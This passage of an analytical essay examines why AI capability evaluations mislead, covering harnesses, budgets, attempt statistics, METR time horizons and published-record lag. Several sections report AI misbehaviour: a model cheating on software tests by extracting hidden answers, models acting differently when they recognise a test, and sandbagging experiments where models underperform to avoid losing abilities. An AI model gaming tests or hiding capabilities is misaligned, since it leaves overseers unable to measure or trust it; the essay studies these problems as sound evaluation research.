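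The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so Astra's 62.7 percent is the score to compare with Sol's 7.8 percent. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, so 99.9 percent is better evidence of Astra's capability, although a score so close to the maximum leaves no room to measure anything stronger. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that people then widely compared that figure with Sol's 7.8 percent, including in TNW's own launch coverage. Sol's improved score of 38.3 percent is not a fair comparison either, because it comes from the public games.

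ARC Prize keeps the harder conditions because it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own visible notes. A low score under those conditions may reflect a real weakness in deciding what to write down, but it doesn't mean that customers will encounter the same weakness in a product with better memory.

A third setup let Astra run code, and Astra built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and separate programs for combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such tools.

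Some changes to a harness affect the score much less. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack on the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 with a version of the harness that prompted the model to keep trying when it gave up early.

### The computing budget

A model that works for longer can try more approaches and check more of its own work. The extra computing costs money, and Brundage and colleagues observe that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the developer's computing budget.

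FrontierMath Erdős shows how a spending limit affects the result. It contains 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a computer can check the answer. In the paper *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model the same problems and budget, so the scores are comparable. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

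Under these rules Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Every failed attempt ran out of budget, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent setup. Across all attempts Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
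|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the fixed budget would have cut off each of those runs before it finished. Someone who saw only the official score of 3 percent would not know that a little more money could be enough to solve these problems.

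The returns to spending were still poor. The official run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five. Counting failed attempts, the additional three solutions cost roughly $67,000 each. Epoch AI changed the setup and the number of attempts along with the budget, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from money alone. It does not treat the five solutions as a benchmark score, and it suggests testing the effect of budgets more systematically in future work.

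Requiring proofs in Lean also uses up budget. An OpenAI model's proof for an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalize a deep result missing from the standard library. A model could therefore find the idea for a proof, but the budget could run out before the proof was in a form a computer could check.

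Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from the manuscripts by OpenAI's unreleased model. Epoch AI complains that companies have disclosed little about how they get such results, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from a stronger model (a larger C) and how much from a larger budget.

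### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chances of another. The model fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5 percent of attempts at a task, it has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 independent attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. A tester who runs the task once will probably see a failure, while an attacker who can try 50 times and can tell when an attempt has worked will probably succeed.

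The same reasoning puts a limit on what failures can prove. Suppose a model fails in all n runs of a test. By the usual convention, the upper bound on p is the value at which such a run of failures would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the upper bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 20 failures the upper bound is 14 percent, and at that rate someone with 10 attempts would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. It takes 299 failures to bring the bound below 1 percent.

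Few tests repeat a task that many times. Anthropic ran five trials per vulnerability in each version of its ExploitBench test. If all five trials on one vulnerability failed, the upper bound on the model's success rate would be 45 percent.

Epoch AI's attempts are stronger evidence about the whole set of problems than about any single one. Three failures on one conjecture put an upper bound of 63 percent on Astra's chance of success per attempt, which excludes very little. But Astra failed in all 172 attempts on the 63 problems it never solved. If those attempts were independent, its average chance of success per attempt was below about 1.7 percent. Some of these problems may be within its reach, but most probably are not, at least with the budgets and setups that Epoch AI tried.

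The first formula can mislead when people apply it to an average over many tasks. Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7 percent. If its chance had been 7 percent on every problem, its six successes in six attempts at problem 74 would have been almost impossible. Astra reliably solved two problems, sometimes solved three others and never solved the rest.

If a model solves 5 percent of tasks every time and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 5 percent, and it will still have solved only 5 percent of the tasks after 10 attempts at each. A model with an independent 5 percent chance of solving every task on each attempt would have the same average but would solve about 40 percent of the tasks after 10 attempts. Repetition helps most with tasks the model sometimes solves, so testers need results for each task as well as the average.

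Attempts may also not be independent if they share a cause of failure. A filter that blocks a request will probably block it again, a bug in the harness can spoil every run, and a model may keep making the same mistake. In such cases 50 failures may provide little more information than one, and the 3/n rule gives false reassurance. If the model can read notes from its earlier attempts, though, later ones may go better than the formula predicts. Real attackers may also alert the target or get their accounts closed with their first attempts.

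The same caution applies to tests for harm, because the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen, as Brundage and colleagues observe.

### Several poor conditions at once

An outsider may have a filtered version of the model, a basic harness, a small budget and few runs, all at once. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a rough model of how such losses combine. If each of nine independent conditions let a tester see 95 percent of a model's capability, the tester would see 63 percent overall. At 90 percent each, the tester would see 39 percent. With figures drawn partly from published comparisons, they get about 12 percent.

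That last number deserves little weight. Four of the comparisons behind it also involve a change of model, so they do not isolate the effect of the test conditions. The authors also acknowledge that the conditions interact, and one can make up for another. In ARC Prize's results, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum took Astra from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, but only from 98.0 to 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter. A tester who had switched to the Provider Adapter would have had almost nothing left to gain from the effort setting, but the multiplication is valid only if each loss stays the same whatever happens to the others.

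Scaling up an outsider's score by a standard correction is therefore unsafe. Testers can learn more by changing one condition at a time on the same tasks and checking whether the score is still rising when they run out of money or access.

### When strong elicitation overstates

Heavy elicitation can overstate what most people would get from a model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score taken without the filters describes a version the public cannot access. For a business choosing a model, the relevant score is the filtered one, including refusals. Epoch AI's $220,000 search is also far beyond what an ordinary subscriber could do.

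This objection applies to some kinds of elicitation more than others. OpenAI says it already uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. In that case, the better harness is closer to ordinary use than the basic one, and the low score misled users.

Counting the best of many attempts can also overstate what a model can do for a user. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, but a user who tries once still has a 5 percent chance. The extra attempts help only if the user can recognise a right answer among the wrong ones. That is easy with a Lean proof, and fairly easy with an exploit, which either works or does not. With a laboratory procedure, a novice might need an experiment to check each suggestion, and the 92 percent figure would then be a poor guide to the novice's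 chance of success.

Testers can also overestimate a model by trying several setups and reporting the best score. If six setups are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five points, the best score will be about six points too high on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing a setup on one group of tasks and scoring it on another. Charnock and colleagues expect that more time and resources would reduce both overestimates and missed capabilities, because evaluators could repeat their tests and would understand the model better.

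How much capability attackers could get from a model depends on their access and resources. A poorly funded criminal with an ordinary account has to get past the model's filters, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that this is extremely difficult, though not impossible, on Fable 5.1. A government that stole the model's weights would face no outside filter and could pay for a good harness and thousands of attempts. A developer worried about theft therefore needs to know how the model scores without safeguards, even if no customer will ever use that version.

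## When the tests themselves fail

A tester with the developer's strongest model, no filters, a good harness and plenty of money can still get the wrong answer from a bad test. The tasks may be too easy, or the model may get credit without doing them. It may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. These errors make up the rest of A − M. Better access does not by itself remove them, and the developer's own staff face them too.

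### From task results to a time horizon

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls METR's time-horizon chart the most famous chart in AI. The method behind the chart shows why a ceiling causes problems.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Then it runs the model on every task several times. Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve that METR (2026) describes in a March note on its modelling choices gives the probability of success as

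p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

METR estimates h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed results most likely. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives

80 percent time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that h is roughly 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6, which gives an 80 percent horizon of only about 1.2 hours.

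A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of around two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

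### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Suppose a model succeeds on 70 percent of eight-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Rearranging the formula gives h = 8 × (7/3)^(1/β), which is about 19 hours if the slope β is 1 and 33 hours if it is 0.6. Without longer tasks to test the model on directly, METR has to estimate the slope from tasks of eight hours or less.

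Something like this happened with Opus 4.6. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks, where the curve would normally predict almost certain success, and those failures made the fitted curve shallower. METR recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although that is a strictly better performance, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

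When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

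The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, which contains the entire interval for Mythos Preview. David Rein of METR said of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Comparisons between models are a little more precise than the overlapping intervals suggest, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. But in a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) still sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the last one.

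A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. About 15 percent of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from just under 12 hours to a little over seven. Almost all the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks.

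METR's analysis mostly suggests that measured horizons overstate the abilities of models near the ceiling of its tests. The people estimating task lengths are often wrong, and 80 percent of their estimates fall only within a factor of four of the true length. Tasks listed as very long are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this noise might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect. Most of the other reasonable methods it tried also gave lower 50 percent horizons. In the identity, A − M may be negative here, but nobody can be confident of its sign.

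The long-run trend is more reliable than any single estimate, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and a twofold error barely changes the slope. The choice of tasks matters more over shorter periods. Switching to the new suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, became saturated in about 14 months. At the benchmark's launch in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent on the original 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

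Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 percent of its problems. If a share e of a test's official answers is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − e, and testers may mistake that ceiling for the model's limit. METR gives an extreme example in which faulty tasks keep every model's score below 98 percent. Its method would then put every model's 99 percent time horizon at zero.

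Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if everyone scores 95 percent, companies may be training on the benchmark. M could then overstate how well the models would do on new problems of the same kind, even though the test has no room left to measure further progress.

Harder replacements can be expensive. Someone asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, just 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began.

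### Longer and less tidy tasks

In November 2026, METR released new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

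Open-ended tasks, such as proposing an evaluation worth running, are slower to score than programs a computer can test, and they leave more room for disagreement because a person has to judge the result. They are still worth using because self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, such as METR's older ones, make models look better at real work than they are. Much real work depends on knowing a codebase or a colleague's intentions.

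OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 percent in March. On the curve above, a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed on about 70 percent of three-hour tasks. The two figures concern different models and different work, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, anyone who took a 12-hour horizon to mean that agents could reliably handle an afternoon of research would have expected too much. OpenAI's agents also succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at launching them (35 percent), a difference that a single horizon cannot show.

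### Cheating on the test

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is the clearest case in which good access did not lead to a reliable estimate. Besides the access described earlier, METR had a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. The evaluation still produced three incompatible estimates, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

The problem was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same basic harness.

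When a model cheats, the tester loses the result of an honest attempt. Suppose a model attempts a task n times, with s honest successes, f honest failures and k cheating runs. Let r be the share of those k runs that would have succeeded without cheating. The success rate that the tester wants is

(s + rk)/n

Nobody observed r, so each way of scoring the cheating runs amounts to a guess about it.

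| Treatment of cheating runs | What it assumes about r | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | r = 0 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | r is the same as in the honest runs, s/(s + f) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | r = 1 | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose 10 runs of a task include three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating runs. The success rate is 30 percent if the cheating runs count as failures, 50 percent if they are excluded and 70 percent if they count as successes. That range is already wide for a single task, and it becomes wider when results are converted into a time horizon if the affected tasks are among the few long ones.

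METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if the aim is to credit only work done within the rules, but it treats a model that took a shortcut on an easy task as if it could not do the task. Counting cheating as success would credit the model with a skill it may not have, because finding a bug in a test environment usually takes a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure.

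Discarding the runs that involved cheating works only if the model cheats regardless of how hard it finds the task. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easier ones and the estimate comes out too high. If every run of a task involved cheating, s + f is zero and the task drops out altogether. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain why its interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

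Sol's rank also depends on the choice of rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. At 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of both. METR's own test could not settle the question. METR thought Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI.

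METR could learn more about r by repairing the faulty tasks and running them again. It also suspects that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating. Its reviewers use language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Any cheating they miss counts as success, which raises the model's score with no sign of the error in the results.

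### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model can recognise a test without sandbagging, just as most students recognise an exam and try harder. But to hide a skill only during tests, a model would need some way to recognise them.

Models could already distinguish tests from real use fairly well in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li,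 Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) present a tool that measures this ability and how easily models can recognise a particular benchmark. It works with any test built for Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing framework, so evaluators can run it on new benchmarks.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The starting rates differ, so only the change within each pair is meaningful, but in both cases o3 took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned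 a test.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5 percent of cases, while the model mentioned such awareness in 0.8 percent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

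These experiments measured how models tend to behave. They are good evidence that honesty tests can mislead, but weaker evidence that a model will score below its ability on chemistry or programming tests.

### Deliberate underperformance

Early experiments on sandbagging tested capability directly. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test along with documents about its consequences. In one condition, the documents gave the model a reason to do well. In another, they indicated that a high score would lead the developers to remove its arithmetic ability. Accuracy fell from 99 percent in the first condition to 34 percent in the second for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 82 to 62 percent for OpenAI's o1. Some other models showed no such drop. All of these models are now old, and the documents made the incentive unusually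 obvious, so the result shows that models could sandbag, but not how often they do so in an ordinary test.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid capabilities by training models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover those capabilities without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full capability, and sometimes restored other locked skills as well. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them, often worked too.

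Other methods are less dependable. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid capabilities more thoroughly. Better prompts recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the most thoroughly hidden capabilities.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams against each other. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. The other team tried to identify those models using outputs, internal activity and further training, but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score afterward did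 not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Whether the model was hiding a skill or learned it on the spot matters less when the goal is to estimate capability. If one demonstration is enough to bring out the skill, anyone who can fine-tune the model can use it. A tester can report the higher score without determining whether the model was hiding the skill.

More seriously, the method may not work on the tasks that matter most. Researchers need a correct demonstration, or at least a reliable way to reward success, and they may have neither for a research project lasting several weeks. Reinforcement learning also works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. In these last three experiments, the researchers themselves had made the models underperform. A model that had come to underperform in some other way might not respond to training as readily.

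### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators now need much deeper access than most get. It asks for the model's raw reasoning, its internal activity as it answers, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to have an equivalent tool. Apollo reasons that a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and that safety training may teach a model to express less without changing what it represents internally. A tester who sees only outputs or written reasoning would then miss the problem.

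Apollo goes further and tells evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. This assumption is a reasonable precaution when a missed capability could be catastrophic, but the measured rates do not show that it is true. Apollo also has a stake in this, since it tests models for AI companies and would use the access it recommends.

The experiments support the request for fine-tuning access better than the rest of the request. Fine-tuning has repeatedly recovered hidden capabilities, and outsiders can't fine-tune a closed model unless the developer provides a way to do it. Reading internal activity has a weaker record. It showed that Mythos Preview's written reasoning left out much of the apparent awareness, but the auditing team, which also had internal access, could not reliably identify the sandbagging models. Suppressing a pattern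 associated with awareness may also change other things about the model, so a different result may not match what the model would do in real use.

Fine-tuning access is therefore worth asking for even if the tools for reading a model's internals stay unreliable. But it would not have given METR more 16-hour tasks for Mythos Preview, or shown how often Sol would have succeeded without exploiting loopholes. For those measurements, METR, OpenAI and Anthropic all needed longer tasks and fewer loopholes.

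## What reaches the published record

The last term of the identity, M − P, is the difference between what an outsider's test measures and the latest published result. It is positive when a tester has a higher result that is unpublished because the paper is still in review, a contract forbids publication or, with some government tests, officials withhold the figures. It is negative when a published claim is stronger than an independent check would support.

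Few people test models themselves. Most form their view of AI from what researchers and companies publish, so whether outsiders underestimate AI depends partly on how old, complete and accurate those publications are.

### Academic papers and the models they test

*Frontier Lag*, which Gringras and Salahshoor first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, measures how far academic evaluations trail the best available models. A search of OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to select those that tested a named model on an applied task, for example in medicine, law, education or programming, which left 18,574. Two people coded a sample by hand to check the classifications.

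A study of 12,668 papers compared the best model each paper tested with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over most of the period studied, so the typical paper's best model was about 10 months behind the best one available. Only 17 percent of papers tested the best available model.

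The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about test dates. Only 18 percent of the papers with analysable full text state when the tests took place. For the others, the study assumed 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Assuming a full year's delay instead lowers the overall median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84, which is roughly the gap a reader faces on the day a paper comes out. Many papers also say only "ChatGPT", which the study counted as the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. A rule that takes the paper's date into account lowers the median to 9.01.

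The gap was positive under every assumption tried, and it widened by about four points a year. In the identity, the part of the gap that exists on the day of the test counts toward A − M, because the researchers could have tested a better model. Time spent in review then adds to M − P.

Readers often cannot correct for the lag. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21 percent of full texts and 2 percent of abstracts state whether the researchers switched it on. An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general instead of the model tested. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may not learn that the researchers used a small, cheap model without tools.

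Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change with a newer model. They checked whether papers with negative conclusions tended to use weaker models and found no significant link. This counts against the simple explanation that academics are pessimistic about AI because they test old models. The search missed perhaps 40 percent of the relevant papers in two large topic areas, though the models tested in those papers seem to be no closer to the frontier.

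### A laboratory trial with mid-2025 models

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a careful study that was already out of date when it was published. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters like those that lowered Fable 5's scores probably do not explain the results.

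For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. That difference is well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

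The researchers then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

So few participants finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore consistent with either no effect or a fairly large one.

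Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, 180 days after the last session. The best models were improving by 14 to 15 index points a year, so they had gained about seven points by then, although a general index is a poor guide to how much a model helps someone doing laboratory work.

Some of the findings will last longer than others. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, a weakness later models may not share. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it, which better text answers would not change. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users, so access alone was not enough. The internet-only group's success rate does not depend on any model, so later trials can use it as a baseline.

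The trial is good evidence that a high score on a biology benchmark does not translate directly into success in a laboratory. It does not show how much a late-2026 model would help a novice, and the paper warns against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Forecasts give a more direct test of whether people underestimate AI, because they record beliefs that can be checked later. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which both groups were asked to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's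 GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

That score comes from problems for the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, and FRI cautions that scores on later sets may be lower. The forecast for 2026 is too low regardless, because the question will resolve at 33 percent or more. But the score is only a rough measure of ability. According to a comment below FRI's post, the set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts' forecast was off by about three problems. By the formula given earlier, a score of five out of 15 has a standard error of 12 percentage points. Four earlier models each solved just one problem, but between them they solved three different ones.

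Another group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 2025 outcomes with predictions from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not a typical sample of outsiders. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

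The biggest miss was on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it because these would invite scrutiny. That amounted to predicting a large M − P, but the companies did publish their high scores.

Subject experts and superforecasters predicted that AI would more than double the share of novices who completed the biology trial's core tasks, from 12 percent without it to 27 percent with it. Both figures were too high.

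| Question | Median or average forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 (FRI) | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Cybench, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering, 2025 (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
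| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Novices completing core laboratory tasks with AI (Hong and colleagues) | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |

The AI Digest group also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate of how much AI can help non-experts. This is weaker evidence than a benchmark score, because events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often and OpenAI was judging its own model.

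### Claims that outsiders judged too strong

Developers increasingly present their models as contributors to research. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could handle a whole research question. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent the central question of each. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing for experiments and full web access, but it could not look up the answers because the findings were not yet online.

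The original papers' authors then graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had done all the engineering without help, but its research judgement was much weaker. It tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within 10 hours and spent less than half its budget for model use. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, many of which the human authors later raised too, it mostly added caveats and carried on.

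The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Opus 4.8 was not the strongest model available by then, since Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, so the study has some of the lag that Gringras and Salahshoor describe. A repeat on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness produced similar failures, so a poor setup is a less likely explanation. The study does not contradict OpenAI's claim about saved weeks, because an agent can speed up a team's engineering without being able to choose a good experiment, but it does weaken the case for treating that claim as evidence that agents can do research alone.

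Earlier claims about AI-written research often relied on conference reviewers who did not know an AI had written the paper. Kirgis and colleagues object that a company can submit many papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If each paper had an independent 10 percent chance of acceptance, a company that submitted 20 would have an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Reviews are also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

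Claims of scientific discovery can overstate what a model did by itself. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a research group replies that it had already studied the enzyme for years and had shared its findings with the model. If the group is right, the result shows what the model can do with specialists' findings to build on, which is less than making the discovery by itself. This wouldn't make the biology wrong. To settle how much the model added, outsiders would need to see what the group gave it and what it produced.

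### What system cards leave out

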